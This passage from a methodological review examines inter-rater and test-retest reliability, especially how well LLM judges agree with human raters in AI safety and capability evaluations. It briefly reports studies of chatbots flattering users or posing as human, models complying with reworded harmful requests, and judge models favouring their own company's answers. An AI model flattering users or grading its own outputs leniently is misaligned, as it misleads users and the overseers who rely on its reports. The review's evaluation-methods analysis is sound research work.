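| Independence | State whether raters worked independently (item 9); describe blinding and the clinical information available (item 8) | Did professionals take the measurements, and assign the scores, without knowing the other scores for the same patients? (standards 4 and 5) | Not covered |
| Interval | Give the time between repeated measurements (item 8) | Were patients stable in between, was the interval appropriate, and were conditions otherwise similar? (standards 1 to 3) | Not covered |
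| Sample | Explain the sample size and sampling method (items 6 and 7); give the actual numbers of raters, subjects and repeats (item 11); describe the raters and subjects (item 12) | Not covered | At least 30 varied subjects and 3 raters where possible |
| ICC form | Describe the statistical analysis (item 10) | Did the authors calculate an ICC, describe its model or formula, and match it to the design? (standard 7) | Give the software, the model, single or average rating, and consistency or absolute agreement |
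| Confidence interval | Report statistical uncertainty with each estimate (item 13) | Not covered | Report the 95 percent interval and base the verbal label on it |

GRRAS covers reporting, so a paper can satisfy item 9 by stating that the raters worked together. Reviewers use the COSMIN tool to judge the design itself, rating each standard as very good, adequate, doubtful or inadequate. Blinding is rated "very good" if there is evidence that the raters did not know the other scores, "adequate" if there are good reasons to assume so, and "doubtful" if it is unclear. If the paper doesn't state the interval, that standard is also rated "doubtful".

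Reviewers often take a study's lowest rating on any item as its overall rating, as *Using 3D and 4D digital human modeling in extended reality-based rehabilitation*, a review of rehabilitation technology, does. Under that rule, one missing sentence about blinding can make an otherwise excellent study "doubtful". The rule is strict but reasonable, because raters who can see earlier scores can copy them, and no other number in the paper can make up for missing information about blinding.

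The tool is more lenient about statistics. It rates an ICC as "adequate" even when the authors don't describe the model, although the choice of form can change the value greatly. It gives the same rating to a kappa for ordered categories when the weights aren't described. Mokkink and colleagues developed the tool by surveying 52 experts in rounds, with 67 percent agreement needed for consensus. Only about half of the panel supported this rating for kappa, so the steering committee made the decision. Reviewers who use the tool should still ask for the ICC form and the kappa weights.

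Koo and Li's minimum of 30 subjects and 3 raters is a rule of thumb. Mondal and colleagues calculated the sample sizes needed for a confidence interval 0.2 wide, and by their figures 30 subjects are more than enough if the true ICC is 0.90 but too few if it is 0.80 or lower. The subjects should also be no more varied than the people the instrument is meant for.

A careful reviewer would question the confidence interval even in Koo and Li's teaching example. A hypothetical researcher measures 35 patients with curved spines three times each and reports an ICC of 0.78 with an interval of 0.72 to 0.84. For 35 patients, the consistency formula gives a wider interval, about 0.65 to 0.87, and the absolute-agreement interval that the example calls for is usually wider still. The example's conclusion of "moderate" to "good" reliability still holds with the consistency interval.

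None of the three guides explicitly covers whether the authors calculated the coefficient before or after discussion, or whether the raters had trained on the test items, so a reviewer has to add those questions. Another gap is the origin of the items. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* suggests adding to GRRAS a description of the database the cases were drawn from and a definition of the reference diagnosis.

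### What to request from the authors

**The full rating table** should have one row per item, in the order in which the raters worked, and one column per rater. A reviewer can use it to recalculate any coefficient, count how often each rater used each label, and find repeated items. It can also contain signs of copying, such as two raters skipping the same items, making the same odd mistakes, or agreeing on a long run of items. If two raters independently agree on 80 percent of 100 items, the chance of 30 agreements in a row somewhere in the list is about 2 percent. Such a run may have an innocent cause, for example if the easy items came last, so it is a reason to ask what changed at that point.

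The labels raters assigned before any discussion give their true independent agreement. Comparing these with the final labels shows what share of disagreements the raters resolved and who gave way. If 18 of 20 disagreements went in favour of the senior rater, the consensus labels are close to one person's opinion, and the paper should not describe them as the judgement of a panel.

A record of who rated what, and when, shows whether every item had the same raters, which determines whether a two-way ICC is appropriate. The dates give the actual retest interval for each item, which matters because a mean of nine days could include many same-day retests. The record should also mark the items that the team used for training and any rater who wrote the instructions. Such a rater may agree with a close colleague far more often than with a newcomer who has only the written text.

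**The software, its version and the formula.** A line of code is better than a description because it shows whether the coefficient is weighted, whether it applies to one rater or to an average, and how the program handled an undefined kappa. The meta-analysis of statistical models reports an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.923 for the mean of two ratings, so a reader can convert it to 0.923 / (2 − 0.923) = 0.86 for one coder.

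Reviewers can ask how many items were excluded, why, and at what stage. The number alone is enough to calculate a worst case. Suppose a paper reports 90 percent agreement on 180 items after excluding 20, so the raters agreed on 162 items. If they disagreed on all 20 excluded items, agreement on the full 200 was 81 percent, and if they agreed on all of them, it was 91 percent. If the labels are split evenly between two categories, kappa lies between 0.62 and 0.82.

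Excluded results are also informative. The DSM-5 team published a separate table of the seven adult trials that had too few patients for a precise kappa. One of these, for mild traumatic brain injury in Dallas, had a kappa of 0.68 with an interval from 0.19 to 0.87, while the larger trial in Houston had a kappa of 0.36. If the small trial had been left out, readers would not know that estimates for the same diagnosis differed so much.

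If a team kept only the consensus labels, nobody can recover the independent agreement. The remedy is a small new study in which two people who took no part in the discussions separately label a random sample of the items, without seeing the old labels. Fifty items give a rough estimate of the agreement between these two people, which replaces the missing coefficient for raters of that kind. Comparing their labels with the old consensus also shows whether the original team had settled on interpretations that outsiders don't share.

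## Inter-rater reliability in AI safety and capability evaluations

In most AI evaluations that grade free text, an LLM judge scores thousands of outputs, and a few people score a sample of them, usually between 50 and 200. The team reports how well the judge agrees with the people and relies on that figure for the outputs that nobody checked.

People may check only a small fraction of a judge model's scores. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collected the reasoning and final answers of 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each, about 1.2 million texts in all. Two judge models scored the texts on 20 safety principles, while three people scored 80 texts. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage emotional dependence, for example by flattering users or presenting themselves as human. Its judge model gave more than 90,000 verdicts, while people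 labelled 90 responses in one study and 180 in another.

Four other safety studies from 2026 report agreement among human raters. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) removed the alarming words from harmful requests and measured how often models then complied. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined phone-use agents, which operate a phone's apps for the user, at risky moments such as a payment screen. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) deleted half of the user's last message in medical conversations and checked whether models detected the gap. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tried to make refusals more supportive for people who may be in distress.

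| Subject | Items that people rated | Raters per item | Agreement between people | Agreement of the judge with people | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded harmful requests | 100 responses | 3 | 82% on safety, 77% on practicality | 90% and 94% with the majority label | Bootstrap |
| Reasoning and final answers | 80 texts, counted as 1,600 scores | 3 | Kappa 0.62 for reasoning, 0.68 for answers | Kappa 0.71 and 0.74 | None |
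| Emotional dependence, first study | 90 responses, counted as 180 comparisons | 2 | Kappa 0.76 | Kappa 0.71 | None |
| Emotional dependence, second study | 180 responses | 2 | Kappa 0.73 | Kappa 0.65 | None |
| Phone-use agents | 198 outputs | 2 | Kappa 0.78 for typical outputs, 0.75 for borderline ones | No judge; fixed rules score the outputs | Bootstrap by case |
| Missing medical information | 50 responses to 33 prompts | 3 | Kappa 0.47 to 0.88, depending on the pair | Kappa 0.20 to 0.43 with the majority label | Bootstrap by prompt |
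| Supportive refusals | 50 answers to 25 prompts | 2 | Kappa 0.20 to 0.89, depending on the criterion | Kappa 0.57 and 0.61 overall | None |

CourtGuard had a much larger human sample than any of these, with 850 responses and three annotators. The coefficients in the table are not a ranking of the studies, because the labels and their base rates differ between studies.

### What counts as one item

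In the first study by Huang and colleagues, two people labelled each of the 90 responses, and the paper compares the judge with both. The 180 comparisons aren't independent, because the judge gave only one verdict per response and an odd verdict can produce two disagreements. The approximate formula for kappa gives the judge's 0.71 an interval of ±0.11 with 180 independent items and ±0.15 with 90, and the correct width lies between the two. Either interval is too wide to tell whether the judge agreed with the people slightly better or clearly worse than they agreed with each other (0.76).

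The 1,600 scores in *Chain of Risk* come from rating 80 texts on 20 principles. Each text is either a piece of reasoning or a final answer, so if the two types are equally common, each row of the results covers about 40 texts, or 800 scores. Even a correlation of 0.1 between scores on the same text would give a design effect of 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9, so those 800 scores would provide about as much information as 280 independent ones.

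Many of the 1,600 scores are also easy to agree on. For example, nearly every rater gives a text about picking a lock the lowest score on environmental safety and medical misinformation. The exact agreement of 81 to 87 percent on the five-point scale includes these easy scores.

The team's main results also combine scores, counting a text as unsafe if it scores at least 4 on any principle. Raters who rarely disagree on single scores can still disagree often on that verdict. Suppose two raters each have an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly giving a harmless text a 4 or more on each of 20 principles. They agree on 98 percent of the principle-level flags, but each rater flags about 18 percent (1 − 0.99^20) of harmless texts as unsafe, so they agree on the verdict for only about 70 percent of harmless texts. A reviewer should ask for kappa on the verdict.

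Tang and colleagues and Afrasyab both avoid the counting problem by resampling whole cases or prompts when they calculate intervals. In the phone study, this barely widened the interval. For the 158 typical outputs, it runs from 0.69 to 0.87 when calculated by case and from 0.70 to 0.87 with the simple formula. Readers can rely on the interval because the paper shows the adjustment, even though it turned out to be small.

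The phone study also took care to keep its raters independent. The two experts, who both work in product operations, did not see which model had produced an output, the reference label, the automatic score or each other's answers. The study calculated agreement from the labels they gave before a third expert settled the differences. In an earlier check of candidate cases for the benchmark, reviewers could see the initial label, but Tang and colleagues describe that step as quality control and don't present it as agreement. The two experts' kappa doesn't measure how often the fixed scoring rules give the same label as the experts, and the results for the eight agents depend on those rules.

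### Whether the judge beats the people

Golchin and Wetter report that the judge agreed with the consensus of three experts 90 percent of the time, while pairs of experts agreed with each other 82 percent of the time. They conclude that the judge's agreement is higher than the humans'. The two percentages are not comparable, because a majority vote of three people contains fewer mistakes than one person's labels, so any competent rater will agree with it more often.

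Suppose each expert is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent:

1. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong: 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
2. The majority of three is right when at least two are right: 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.
3. A fourth expert, no better than the others, agrees with the majority at a rate of 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 0.88.

| Each person is right | Two people agree | An equally good fourth rater agrees with the majority of three |
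|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 74% |
| 85% | 75% | 81% |
| 87% | 77% | 84% |
| 90% | 82% | 88% |
| 95% | 91% | 94% |

On safety, a judge exactly as good as one of the experts would produce six points of the eight-point gap between 82 and 90 percent. The remaining two points are well inside the interval of 83 to 95 percent. This calculation assumes that the experts make mistakes independently. If they instead agreed on every easy response and guessed on the hard ones, the majority label on a hard response would also be a guess, and a fourth expert would match it no more often than the experts match each other. Real raters fall somewhere between these cases, so the fair comparison figure is between 82 and 88 percent.

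On practicality, or whether the harmful details in a response would work in the real world, the judge matched the consensus 94 percent of the time (interval 89 to 98 percent). Pairs of experts agreed 77 percent of the time, for which the table gives 84 percent as the fair comparison. The judge is well above that, but this may be because one label was much more common than the other, which is also why Golchin and Wetter left out kappa.

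The printed percentages allow a test. Pairwise agreement of 77.33 percent among three people on 100 responses means that all three agreed on 66 responses and split two to one on 34. These invented counts would produce it:

| Experts' votes for "practical" | Responses |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 62 |
| 2 of 3 | 34 |
| 0 of 3 | 4 |

Here 85 percent of the experts' ratings are "practical", and Fleiss' kappa among the experts is 0.13. A judge that always answered "practical" would match the consensus on 96 of the 100 responses, more than the real judge did. The actual counts may be quite different, and publishing them would show whether the paper's judge did better than one that always gives the same answer.

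The simplest fair method is to compare individuals with individuals. *Chain of Risk* does this by averaging agreement over all judge-human pairs and, separately, over all human-human pairs. The judges still agree with humans more than humans agree with each other, with a kappa of 0.71 against 0.62 for reasoning and 0.74 against 0.68 for final answers.

One weak human rater can make model judges appear to agree with humans more often than humans agree with each other. Suppose two of three people and both judges are equally good and agree with each other 85 percent of the time, while the third person agrees with everyone only 70 percent of the time. The third person is in two of the three human pairs, so average human agreement is (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.75. That person is in only two of the six judge–human pairs, so average judge–human agreement is 0.80. The five-point gap comes entirely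 from the weak rater, since the judges are no better than the other two people.

*Chain of Risk* reports correlations that give some support to this reading. If every rater saw the same true severity with independent errors, the correlation between two raters would be the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For reasoning, human pairs correlate at 0.742 and judge–human pairs at 0.799, which implies a reliability of 0.799² / 0.742 = 0.86 for a judge. Two such judges would correlate at 0.86, but they actually correlate at 0.78. With so few texts, chance could account for the difference. Readers can check for an outlier in the grid Li, Hou and colleagues print, which covers all ten pairs of raters.

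The team also chose the 80 texts to cover all the failure types evenly, but most of the 1.2 million texts are safe. As with any balanced sample, kappa would be lower on texts drawn at random from the 1.2 million.

Huang and colleagues ran the most informative check, a second study with new responses. In the first study, their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with people on 86.7 percent of comparisons and people agreed with each other on 88.9 percent. For the second, they sampled 20 responses for each of nine design requirements, so that the common requirements no longer dominated. The people still agreed on 86.7 percent, but the judge fell to 82.2 percent, and two other judges fell further:

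| Judge | Kappa with people, first study | Kappa with people, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The first study alone could be taken to show that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The second, with twice as many responses and a deliberately mixed sample, suggests a real gap, though its intervals are also wide. Claude Opus 4.6 had an advantage over the other two judges because the team wrote and revised the instructions until that model's verdicts matched the team's own reading. As with any tuned prompt, a reviewer should ask whether the agreement studies included responses used for the revisions.

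### One coefficient for several criteria

Barmina and colleagues had a judge rate each answer on four criteria. A doctoral student in psychology and a business informatics student separately rated the same 50 answers without seeing the judges' scores.

| Criterion | Scale | Kappa between the two people | Judge's kappa with the business student | Judge's kappa with the psychology student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
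| Refuses the request | yes or no | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Uses a recognisable psychological strategy | 1 to 5 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Refers the user to outside help | yes or no | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Fits the user's situation | 1 to 5 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The overall kappas, 0.61 and 0.57, are higher than the averages across the four criteria, 0.56 and 0.50. Part of the difference comes from pooling criteria that use different labels. The overall kappas are "substantial" and "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, but on two of the four criteria, agreement between the judge and a person is hardly better than chance, and so is agreement between people.

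Unweighted kappa counts even a one-point difference on a five-point scale as full disagreement. The judge's scores are within one point of the two people's on 70 to 74 percent of the answers for psychological strategy and 82 to 90 percent for fit. The judge is also more generous, scoring psychological strategy on average 0.56 points higher than the business student and 0.94 higher than the psychology student.

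This matters for the paper's main result, that a special prompt raises the quality of refusals by 28 percent, because the quality score is the plain average of the four criteria. People apply the criterion for referrals to outside help (up 47 percent) almost identically, but the two human raters had a kappa of 0.20 on psychological grounding (up 35 percent). Barmina and colleagues advise against reading much into the absolute scores and use the judge only to compare conditions. That works if the judge scores both kinds of answer equally leniently, but 25 answers of each kind are barely enough to test this.

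Even the kappa of 0.85 for refusals is fragile. The printed agreement figures fit exactly if the business student marked 3 of the 50 answers as not refusing and the psychology student marked the same 3 and one more. If the business student had marked only two of those 3, kappa would have been 0.65. The judge's kappa of 1.00 with both people on the 25 answers written under the special prompt is consistent with all three raters marking the same single answer as not refusing. Without that answer, kappa would have been undefined (0/0).

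The second study by Huang and colleagues also breaks agreement down by criterion, with 20 responses each. People agreed with each other on 90 percent of flattery verdicts, while the three judges agreed with people on only 65 to 70 percent. For artificially human speech, people agreed with each other on 75 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them on 82.5 percent. One response changes the human figure by five points, so these results are better for finding criteria that need clearer wording than for ranking judges. The gap on flattery is worth taking seriously because it is large and all three judges show it.

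### Judges that err in one direction

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge's errors cancel out. In the medical study, a response counted as appropriate if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed uncertainty or asked a question. Two clinicians with no ties to the companies, whom Afrasyab calls O and G, labelled 50 responses. So did Afrasyab, also a physician, who discloses this as a conflict of interest.

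| Rater | Share of the 50 responses marked appropriate |
|---|---|
| Clinician O | 52% |
| Afrasyab | 54% |
| Clinician G | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

GPT-5.5 disagreed with clinician O on 18 responses and was more lenient on 17 of them. As a result, the rate of unsafe overconfidence is 16 percent by GPT-5.5's verdicts and 48 percent by O's. Scoring more responses would not fix this, because errors in one direction don't average out.

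Judges can also agree with one another while all being too lenient. The four judges had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65 across 198 responses, but clinician O agreed with them on only 74 percent of the 31 responses that all four called appropriate.

The two independent clinicians had a kappa of 0.47. Afrasyab attributes part of this low value to the high base rate of "appropriate" labels, since Gwet's AC1 is higher. But AC1 is only 0.03 higher, at 0.50, and the clinicians used the label for 61 percent of responses on average, which is not extreme. They disagreed on 13 of the 50 responses, and the shares in the table imply that G was more lenient on 11 of those. Because one clinician labeled 52 percent of responses "appropriate" and the other 70 percent, kappa could not have exceeded 0.63. Most of the disagreement comes from the clinicians' different standards for "appropriate", and clearer criteria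 might reduce it.

The majority label among the three human raters is also a limited reference because Afrasyab and clinician O agreed on 47 of the 50 responses, so G's opinion decided at most three. Afrasyab therefore treats the consensus as a secondary reference and compares each judge with each independent clinician. More studies should do this when an author is one of the raters.

Judges may also favor models from their own company. GPT-5.5 rated 14 percent of its own answers as overconfident, while judges from the other three companies rated 30 percent of the same answers as overconfident. Part of this gap arises because GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of the other models. Adjusting for general leniency leaves about 11 points of the 16-point gap, but this estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 50 prompts.

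How much a judge's strictness matters depends on the claim. Huang and colleagues had three judges each give verdicts on the same 89,866 checks of whether a response met a particular design requirement. The responses came from 26 models, plus three versions of one model with different amounts of reasoning. On single checks, pairs of judges had kappas of only 0.49 to 0.72. But any two judges' rankings of the 29 entries by violation rate had a rank correlation of at least 0.96, because disagreements on single checks largely cancel out over the roughly 3,100 checks per model. The models' violation rates also range from 14 to 68 percent, and such wide differences make a high rank correlation easier to reach.

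The violation rates depend on which model is the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 violated the requirements in 28.5 percent of checks with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge and in 41.2 percent with GPT-5.4. The ranking of models with similar rates can also change. GPT-4o has a higher violation rate than Grok 4.3 with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge (40.2 against 37.8 percent) but a lower one with GPT-5.4 (44.3 against 46.8 percent). The agreement figures are good enough to support the claim that Grok 4.7 does much better than Grok 3, but a claim that a model violates the requirements "in 28 percent of cases" needs to name the judge.

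### Nine people with a correlation of 0.967

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports far higher human agreement than any of these studies. The 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, tiny by current standards, wrote three responses to each of 100 questions on factual knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored each of the 300 responses from 0 to 100 without seeing the judges' scores or the settings that had produced the response.

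The nine people form 36 pairs. The average Pearson correlation over the pairs is 0.967, the lowest is 0.939 and the highest 0.990. The paper also gives an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.996 for the average of nine ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula gives nearly the same number from the first figure alone:

9 × 0.967 / (1 + 8 × 0.967) = 0.996

So a reviewer should concentrate on the average correlation of 0.967, because the ICC is not separate evidence of reliability. Converted back to a single rater, the ICC of 0.996 becomes about 0.965, almost the same as the correlation. Because this ICC measures absolute agreement, the nine people must also have used almost the same part of the 100-point scale.

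That is unusual for ratings of open-ended text. In *Chain of Risk*, people's scores on a five-point scale correlated at 0.74 to 0.78. Each of the 12 graduate students in the earlier study of grading scales probably had a reliability of about 0.65.

High agreement could reflect wide differences in quality between the responses. If a weak model gives either clearly correct answers or nonsense, raters can easily rank them. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, a correlation of 0.967 implies a typical error of 7 points per rater. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the typical error is less than 4, which would be remarkably precise for nine people judging short texts. A histogram of the 300 average scores would show which case applies.

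The other questions concern how the nine people worked, and a reviewer would put them to any study with such a figure:

- Who were the nine people, and did they have experience in grading?
- Did each of them enter all 300 scores separately, or did they work in a shared file where earlier scores were visible?
- Did they have a model answer, a marking scheme or an example set with scores already filled in?
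- Did they discuss any of the responses before or during the scoring?
- How high is the agreement within each of the five categories, where the responses are more alike?

Readers could answer several of these questions from the table of 2,700 scores. For example, it would show whether raters often gave the same response the same unusual score, such as 37. Matching round numbers mean little, because raters who work alone on a 100-point scale mostly choose round numbers.

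The study's main result depends less on the answers. Tiwari compares the people's average score with those of two small judge models. The correlation is 0.275 for LLaMA-3-8B, with an interval from 0.145 to 0.405, and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B, with an interval from 0.178 to 0.491. Tiwari argues that noise in the human scores is unlikely to explain correlations this low. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the human average's reliability tests this by estimating the correlation with a noise-free human score. With a reliability of 0.996, the correlations barely change. If the nine people had effectively reproduced one person's scores with a reliability of 0.65, the corrected values would be 0.34 and 0.42, which are still low. The judges could be accurate despite these correlations only if the human scores were systematically wrong.

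Both intervals may be a little too narrow, since Tiwari resampled individual responses even though each question has three. The correlations also vary widely by subject. LLaMA-3-8B's correlation is 0.59 on factual knowledge and 0.03 on mathematics, and its scores average 23 points higher than people's. Both judges date from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the much stronger judges in current evaluations.

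### Graders in capability evaluations

Many capability tests need no judge. For Afrasyab's multiple-choice questions, for instance, a program checks the answers against a key. Judges are needed when the task is to produce a piece of work, such as medical advice, a report or a replication of a research paper. OpenAI published figures for the graders of three of its 2025 benchmarks.

Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *HealthBench*, compared their grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians who decided whether responses to health questions met written criteria. They report a macro F1 of 0.71, which is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". If the grader and the physicians mark the same share of criteria as met, this converts directly:

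kappa = 2 × macro F1 − 1 = 0.42

A kappa of 0.42 is near the bottom of Landis and Koch's "moderate" range. But the benchmark scores physicians against other physicians in the same way, and the grader did better than the average physician in five of seven themes. This is a fair comparison between individuals, and it suggests that the criteria are hard for anyone to apply consistently.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on tasks from 44 occupations. Their automated grader agreed with the professionals 66 percent of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. If the model and the expert win about equally often and ties are rare, chance agreement is 50 percent, and kappa is 0.32 for the grader and 0.42 for the professionals. The five-point gap, though small relative to 71 percent,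 is then about a quarter of the professionals' agreement beyond chance.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests models on replicating machine learning papers and reports an F1 of 0.83 between its best judge and human grades. Converting this to a kappa requires knowing the share of requirements that the attempts met. If they met half, and the judge made as many false passes as false fails, the F1 would correspond to 83 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.66. Each replication attempt produces many graded requirements, so the precision of the 0.83 depends more on the number of attempts than on the number of requirements.

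All three figures are specific to a particular judge model and its instructions. Huang and colleagues gave three judges identical instructions and measured kappas from 0.44 to 0.65 on the same responses. A team that replaces an old grader with a newer model therefore needs a new agreement study, even if the newer model is better at nearly all other tasks.

### What reporting standards ask

The medical guides for reliability studies don't specifically address model graders. *STREAM* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, is a standard for how AI developers report their chemical and biological evaluations. Under this standard, developers should describe any human graders and the level of agreement between them. If a model did the grading, they should name it and explain how they validated it.

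A developer asked how reliable its automated judge is could answer with a single percentage. Agreement of 94 percent with the human consensus would look excellent, even if giving every item the same label would score 96 percent. For yes-or-no labels, the most useful addition is a two-by-two table comparing the judge's labels with each person's, along with the number of separate prompts. The table also shows whether the judge's mistakes tend to favour the model under test.

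## Test-retest reliability in AI evaluations

Agreement between a judge and people in one round of scoring doesn't show whether another round would give the same result. Papers often report a figure above 0.95 for this, but what that figure means depends on what the team repeated.

### What a team can repeat

| What the team repeats | What stays fixed | What can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| The judge scores stored outputs again | The model's answers | The judge's inconsistency |
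| The model answers the same prompts again, and the judge scores the new answers | The software and settings | The model's inconsistency as well |
| Someone sets up the whole evaluation again and runs it | The written method | Prompt formatting, time limits and errors in extracting answers as well |
| The team runs the evaluation again months later | The written method | Changes that providers have made to the model or the judge as well |

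Each row adds sources of change to the row above, so a high figure for re-scoring stored outputs doesn't show that the model would earn the same score with new answers. A fixed scoring program can also hide changes in behavior. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes repeat scores that were close because the scoring program gave different sequences of actions the same score. It concludes that the scores showed a stable scorer, not a consistent agent.

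Retests at a later date are the hardest to find. *Reliability without Validity* collected all its data within five weeks and lists stability over longer periods as an open question. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) planned to compare a Gemini judge with an older version of it, but the provider withdrew the older version during the study. Ayyagari was able to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its successor, 4.6, as judges of the same ten models. The two judges ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs in opposite orders.

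### Repeats that can hardly disagree

Some retests produce near-perfect values because the second run has little chance to differ from the first.

A service that caches responses returns its stored answer when it receives the same request twice, so the second answer is a copy and the formula for raters who copy each other applies. If the judge's real retest kappa is 0.80 and half of the second-run answers come from the cache, the study will report a kappa of 0.90.

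A language model normally uses pseudo-random numbers to pick each word, and a program that starts from the same seed draws the same numbers. Two runs with the same seed on the same machine are therefore nearly duplicates.

At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely next word, which removes the deliberate randomness. Most answers therefore repeat across runs, including wrong ones. Small differences remain because providers process many requests together, and rounding can depend on which requests share a batch.

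Ayyagari did not disable caching, and one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict in only 0.13 percent of repeat comparisons on one benchmark. As Ayyagari notes, any changed verdict rules out complete caching, but partial caching could have lowered all the measured rates of change.

Position bias also inflates test-retest agreement when both runs show the answers in the same order. Suppose a judge that always prefers the first answer compares models X and Y on 100 prompts, and a random shuffle puts X first on 50 of them. If both runs use that order, the judge picks X on the same 50 prompts each time, and kappa is 1.00. If the team reshuffles before the second run, the verdicts match on about half of the prompts, and kappa is about 0. A reviewer should ask whether the order changed between runs, whether caching was off, and which seed and temperature the team used.

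### Judges that repeat themselves and still change with the order

*Reliability without Validity* avoided the caching problem by disabling caching. It ran each judge three to five times on every comparison at temperature 0, presented each pair of answers in both orders, and calculated test-retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha across the runs. The text gives 16 judges for this test, but the detailed table lists 17. Five of the judges are shown here with the average.

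| Judge | Retest alpha, MT-Bench | Verdicts that change when the order is swapped, MT-Bench | Retest alpha, JudgeBench | Verdicts that change when the order is swapped, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19% | 0.979 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12% | 0.915 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 4% | 0.974 | 2% |
| GLM-5 | 0.934 | 10% | 0.840 | 23% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18% | 0.878 | 16% |
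| Average of 17 | 0.944 | 10% | 0.913 | 17% |

Qwen 3 8B has the highest retest value on both benchmarks, but on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, more than a third of its verdicts depend on the order of the answers. Anyone choosing a judge by retest value would pick it over Claude Opus 4.6, which is far better at identifying the right answer.

The paper's headline for Qwen 3 8B pairs the 0.992 with a position bias of 0.192, defined as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. That figure does not fit the table, where 19 percent of verdicts change when the answers are swapped. Without ties, a verdict that survives the swap gives each position one win, so only the verdicts that change can create a bias. The bias can't exceed half their share, which is 0.189/2 = 0.095. Nine of the 17 judges exceed this limit on MT-Bench. Ties may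 explain the mismatch, since frequent ties would pull the first answer's share of wins below one half even for an unbiased judge. The two measurements may also cover different comparisons. The share of verdicts that change is safer evidence of position bias, and it supports the same conclusion about Qwen 3 8B.

### Judges with sampling switched on

Model judges are much less consistent across repeated runs when they sample words at random. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three openly available models as judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. The judges labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the source article on SummaC, and compared two conversations at a time on MT-Bench.

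| Judge | Alpha across three runs, SummaC | Alpha across three runs, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict all three times in only 61.3 percent of cases. These alphas are far below the 0.944 average in the larger comparison, which used temperature 0 and mostly other models. A retest value is therefore hard to interpret without its settings.

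Haldar and Hockenmaier advise against simply switching sampling off because doing so lowered accuracy against human labels on SummaC. This evidence is weak, since the drops were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, no larger than the standard deviation between single runs. There is better evidence for taking a majority vote over the three runs, which raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, although voting cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes most of the time.

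In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per task, at temperature 1 and with the order of the answers randomised. Yagubyan's flip rate, the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one, averaged 13.6 percent, but the median was only 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other. Most verdicts were stable, while 8 of the 29 tasks had flip rates above 20 percent for each judge. At temperature 0, the average fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

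The pairs were deliberately close in quality, and the judges scored both answers above 9 out of 10 on average, so the flip rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 72 percent of tasks. But the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote, so the model may have preferred its own answers rather than the first ones.

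Yagubyan also had the judges score each answer separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The ICC for one score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These values are low partly because nearly all the answers were good. The typical error was only about 0.6 points, but the answers differed by little more than that.

### Four numbers for the same inconsistency

Studies measure inconsistency in different ways, so their results are not interchangeable. Suppose a judge prefers answer A in 80 percent of runs and answer B in the rest.

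| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of runs that differ from the usual verdict (Yagubyan) | 20% |
| Chance that two runs disagree (Ayyagari) | 32% |
| Chance that three runs are not unanimous | 48% |
| Chance that ten runs are not unanimous | 89% |

If a judge choosing between two outcomes gives the same verdict 80 percent of the time, the chance that two runs disagree is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent. With two outcomes, this chance is between one and two times Yagubyan's flip rate. An average flip rate of 13.6 percent therefore means that between 14 and 24 percent of single verdicts would change on a rerun. Yagubyan's summary of one in seven is at the lower end of that range.

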